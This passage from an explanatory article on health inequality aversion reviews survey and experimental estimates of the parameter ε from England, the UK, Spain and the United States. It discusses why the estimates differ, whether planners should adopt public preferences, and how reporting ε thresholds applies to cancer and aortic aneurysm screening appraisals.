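In the English survey, the poorest people were also the least healthy, so the answers can't show which disadvantage respondents cared about. *Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti, 2023) separated the two in an experiment with 337 people in the United Kingdom. Participants divided a budget among three imaginary people. Each person's health equalled their share of the budget times a multiplier, which was higher for people who benefited more from treatment. In the first ten rounds, participants saw only initials for the three people. In the next ten, they also saw incomes, which the researchers had assigned at random so that poorer people did not systematically have lower multipliers.

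A participant who maximises a power-family sum gives each person health in proportion to their multiplier raised to the power 1/ε. Suppose two people have multipliers of 1 and 0.5. With an ε of 1, the participant splits the budget equally. With an ε of 3.2, the person with the lower multiplier gets 1.6 times as much of the budget as the other but still ends up with about 20 per cent less health.

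Nobody in the experiment maximised total health. When participants saw only initials, the median ε was 3.2, but 16 per cent of participants had an ε of 0.9 or less and 32 per cent had an ε of 15 or more. When incomes were visible, the median rose slightly, to 3.5. The median participant also gave the poorest of the three people about 9 per cent more weight than the richest at the same level of health, though nearly a quarter of participants favoured the rich. In the final rounds, the researchers told participants how far income had caused the differences in multipliers, and on average this had no effect.

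Most participants therefore seem to have cared more about ill health than about poverty. But at an ε of 3.5, a gain to the poorest fifth in the English survey would count only 1.9 times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth, or about 2.1 times with the extra weight for low income. Responses to that survey implied a ratio of seven. The populations are similar, so much of the difference probably comes from the method.

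### Unequal outcomes or shared risk?

For *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2019) interviewed 422 people in Spain about an imaginary community of 1,000. Respondents compared a baseline, in which everyone would be seriously ill for two weeks, with each of two alternatives. In one, 500 people picked at random would be ill for longer and the rest would not be ill. In the other, there was an even chance that everyone would be ill for longer and an even chance that nobody would be ill. The longer illness lasted three weeks in the first choice and up to six in the last, and the point at which a respondent switched to the baseline showed how averse they were to the alternative. Parallel questions concerned lost weeks of household income.

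A planner who averages a prioritarian sum over the possible outcomes must be as averse to the shared risk as to the unequal outcomes, for the same reason that the split and joint gambles tied for Omar and Lena. The respondents, however, were more averse to the shared risk for health and to the unequal outcomes for income. For health, 46 per cent preferred the unequal outcomes to an equal loss with the same average.

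The income answers fit a planner who averages the EDE, but the health answers show the opposite preference. Abásolo and Tsuchiya also cite two earlier experiments, one about trapped miners and one in which children divided prizes, where people compared the alternatives directly and preferred the shared risk. The Spanish respondents compared each alternative only with a sure loss, so the format may have affected which feature they noticed.

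### Do people's answers fit a sum?

Most of these surveys involve only two groups, so they cannot test separability. A test needs at least a third person whose outcome varies but does not depend on the choice. The British experiment involved three people, and letting the weights depend on people's health rank barely improved the statistical fit. However, Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti point out that their design did not allow a formal test. The result is therefore at most weak evidence that people don't weight others by rank.

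The English questionnaire does test the transfer principle. In its second choice, B adds seven years for the poorest, so the options are (65, 81) and (69, 77). These differ only by a transfer of four years from the richer group to the poorer one. The last two choices test for levelling down, because B gives the richest less than A does and the poorest no more. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) used nearly the same questions, with starting levels of 58 and 72 years. The table shows the share of usable responses of each type.

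| Type of response | England | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the transfer to the poorer group | 16% | 33% |
| Maximises total health | 3% | 1% |
| Gives the poorer group extra but limited weight | 51% | 21% |
| Considers only the worse-off group | 4% | 4% |
| Accepts levelling down | 27% | 41% |

A sum from the power family with an ε of zero or more fits only the second and third types, which make up just over half of the English responses and 22 per cent of the American ones. The median American ε is 9.1, but this is mainly because a small middle group lies between people who favoured the rich and people who accepted levelling down.

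Some people seem to accept levelling down on reflection. About half of the respondents who always chose equal cancer risks cited fairness or a similar reason, and one wrote, "I will always choose equal risk. Get used to it." Twenty-four per cent of those who answered all four comprehension questions correctly still chose equal risks every time.

The American figures for health are harder to trust. Of the 440 people in the table, 65 per cent chose the same programme all seven times, which is also the quickest way to finish. Another 525 people gave answers too inconsistent to use. The median ε was lower among people who took longer. It was 9.1 for those who spent at least five minutes on the questionnaire beyond the three-minute video, 6.2 for at least ten minutes and 4.5 for at least fifteen.

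Better preparation makes more answers usable. Ricci, Kowal and colleagues, in *Adapting a Benefit Trade-Off Instrument to Measure Health Inequality Aversion*, raised the usable share from 33 per cent in a first pilot to 63 per cent. With the adapted questions, Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, found a median ε of 12.12 and that 88 per cent of respondents would give up some total health to reduce inequality. According to Shimamoto and colleagues, the 2025 study screened responses intensively and did not find the same polarisation. They suggest confused respondents may explain some of the extreme answers in their own survey.

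Another difficulty is that people may want to spread small benefits but concentrate large ones. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* (2025) reports that respondents preferred to help only a few people when the benefit to each person was very large. When ε is positive, concentrating a fixed total of health on a few members of an equally healthy group never gives a higher welfare sum than spreading it evenly, so no single value of ε can represent both preferences.

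### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What people chose between | Estimate of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Robson, Asaria and colleagues, England | Healthy years for rich and poor | Median 10.95 |
| Shimamoto and colleagues, United States | Healthy years for rich and poor | Median 9.1 |
| Slejko and colleagues, United States | Healthy years for rich and poor | Median 12.12 |
| Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti, United Kingdom | Ways of dividing a budget among three people | Median 3.2; 1.4 if all choices are pooled |
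| Costa-Font and Cowell, England | Health in different societies | Mean about 0.8 |
| Cropper and colleagues, United States | Cancer risks in two regions | Median 2.8; mean 0.72 without those who always chose equality |

Similar questions can give different values of ε even when people answer them the same way. The median respondents in England and in Shimamoto and colleagues' survey both switched when B added between three and four years for the poorest. The two estimates of ε differ only because the questionnaires started from different levels of health. If respondents focus on the years gained and ignore the starting levels, as Shimamoto and colleagues suspect many do, ε partly reflects the starting levels the researchers chose.

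The way researchers present a question matters too. Dolan, Tsuchiya and colleagues found in *Determining the parameters in a social welfare function using stated preference data* that people's answers depended on what the inequality was and which groups it affected. Their results correspond to an ε of 28.9. Robson and colleagues suggest that their estimate may be lower because respondents first watched a video that encouraged careful thought and had no interviewer to impress. In Cropper's survey, people who answered the income questions first were somewhat more averse to unequal health risks.

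*Eliciting Trade-Offs Between Equity and Efficiency* (Cadham and Prosser, 2023) reviewed 77 studies from 29 countries and found mixed preferences for equity. *Validity, Reliability, and Framing Effects in Equity-Efficiency Trade-Off Studies* (Chechulina, Chu and colleagues) notes that there is still no standard way to ask people about these trade-offs.

### Should a planner use the public's answer?

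The case for using surveys is that a health service spends public money on the public's health, and officials have no special authority to impose their own view of fairness. Officials can't avoid the choice by refusing to set ε, because adding up years of health without weights amounts to setting ε at zero. Very few respondents in these health surveys agreed with that choice. Shimamoto and colleagues argue that decision-makers who face a trade-off between total health and equality need to know what the public values.

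Critics can reply that ε is an ethical judgement, and that surveys measure what people believe, not whether they are right. If a third of Americans would give extra years to the richer and healthier group, that is not in itself a good reason for a hospital to do so. A majority in favour of levelling down would not justify shortening both groups' lives either. Defenders of surveys might answer that only considered judgements should count, but deciding which judgements are good enough is partly an ethical matter.

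Combining the answers raises the same problem. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti simulated a choice between one policy with higher average health and another with less inequality. The first was better at an ε of 1.4, the value they estimated from everyone's pooled choices. But 51 per cent of participants' individual estimates favoured the second. A planner who wants to follow the public must therefore decide whether to use the pooled estimate or a majority vote.

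Surveys seem more useful for challenging a planner's assumptions than for choosing a value of ε. They give a strong reason to question a health service that aims only to maximize total health, since few respondents support that aim across several survey methods, but a much weaker reason to prefer an ε of 11 to one of 3. Boujaoude, Devlin and colleagues (2026) see substantial room to improve the methods so that estimates can routinely inform decisions. The issues they identify include the validity and representativeness of the answers.

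### Reporting where the recommendation changes

Analysts can avoid choosing a single value of ε by calculating the EDE of each option over a range of values and reporting where the best option changes. In an appraisal of bowel cancer screening, a reminder sent to everyone would gain 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, while one targeted at poorer people would gain 3,850. Robson and colleagues report that the targeted reminder becomes better once ε exceeds 8. A committee can then discuss whether a value above 8 is reasonable.

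In *Population Health and Health Inequality Impacts of the National Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Screening Programme*, Premji, Walker and colleagues (2025) used this method to assess the English programme that invites men aged 65 for a scan of the main artery in the abdomen. After subtracting the health lost when the programme displaces other care, they estimated a gain of 317 QALYs overall but a loss of 106 in the most deprived fifth of areas. Screening remains the better option until ε reaches 10. They used 3.5 and concluded that the programme should continue, but a value of 10.95 would have reversed that conclusion.

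The threshold also depends on who bears the losses from displaced care and on attendance and waiting times in each area. If the losses fall equally on all five groups, screening is better at every ε up to 20, the highest value tested. If every area matched the best attendance rates and the shortest waiting times, the threshold would be about 15.

Analysts should report how much weight the threshold gives to different groups' gains, because the same ε can imply very different weights. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (2026) calculates that at an ε of 10, a gain to the most deprived group counts 4.8 times as much as one to the least deprived under one measure of health, and 21.7 times under another. A committee would find these weights easier to judge than an ε of 10.

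Reporting the threshold resolves the dispute when every reasonable value lies on the same side of it. But for the two screening programmes, the thresholds of 8 and 10 fall between the British estimates of 3.5 and 10.95. The median respondent's answers in the English survey don't settle either case, because they fit any ε above about 7.4. A committee would have to decide for itself how much total health to give up for the most deprived group, and explain why.
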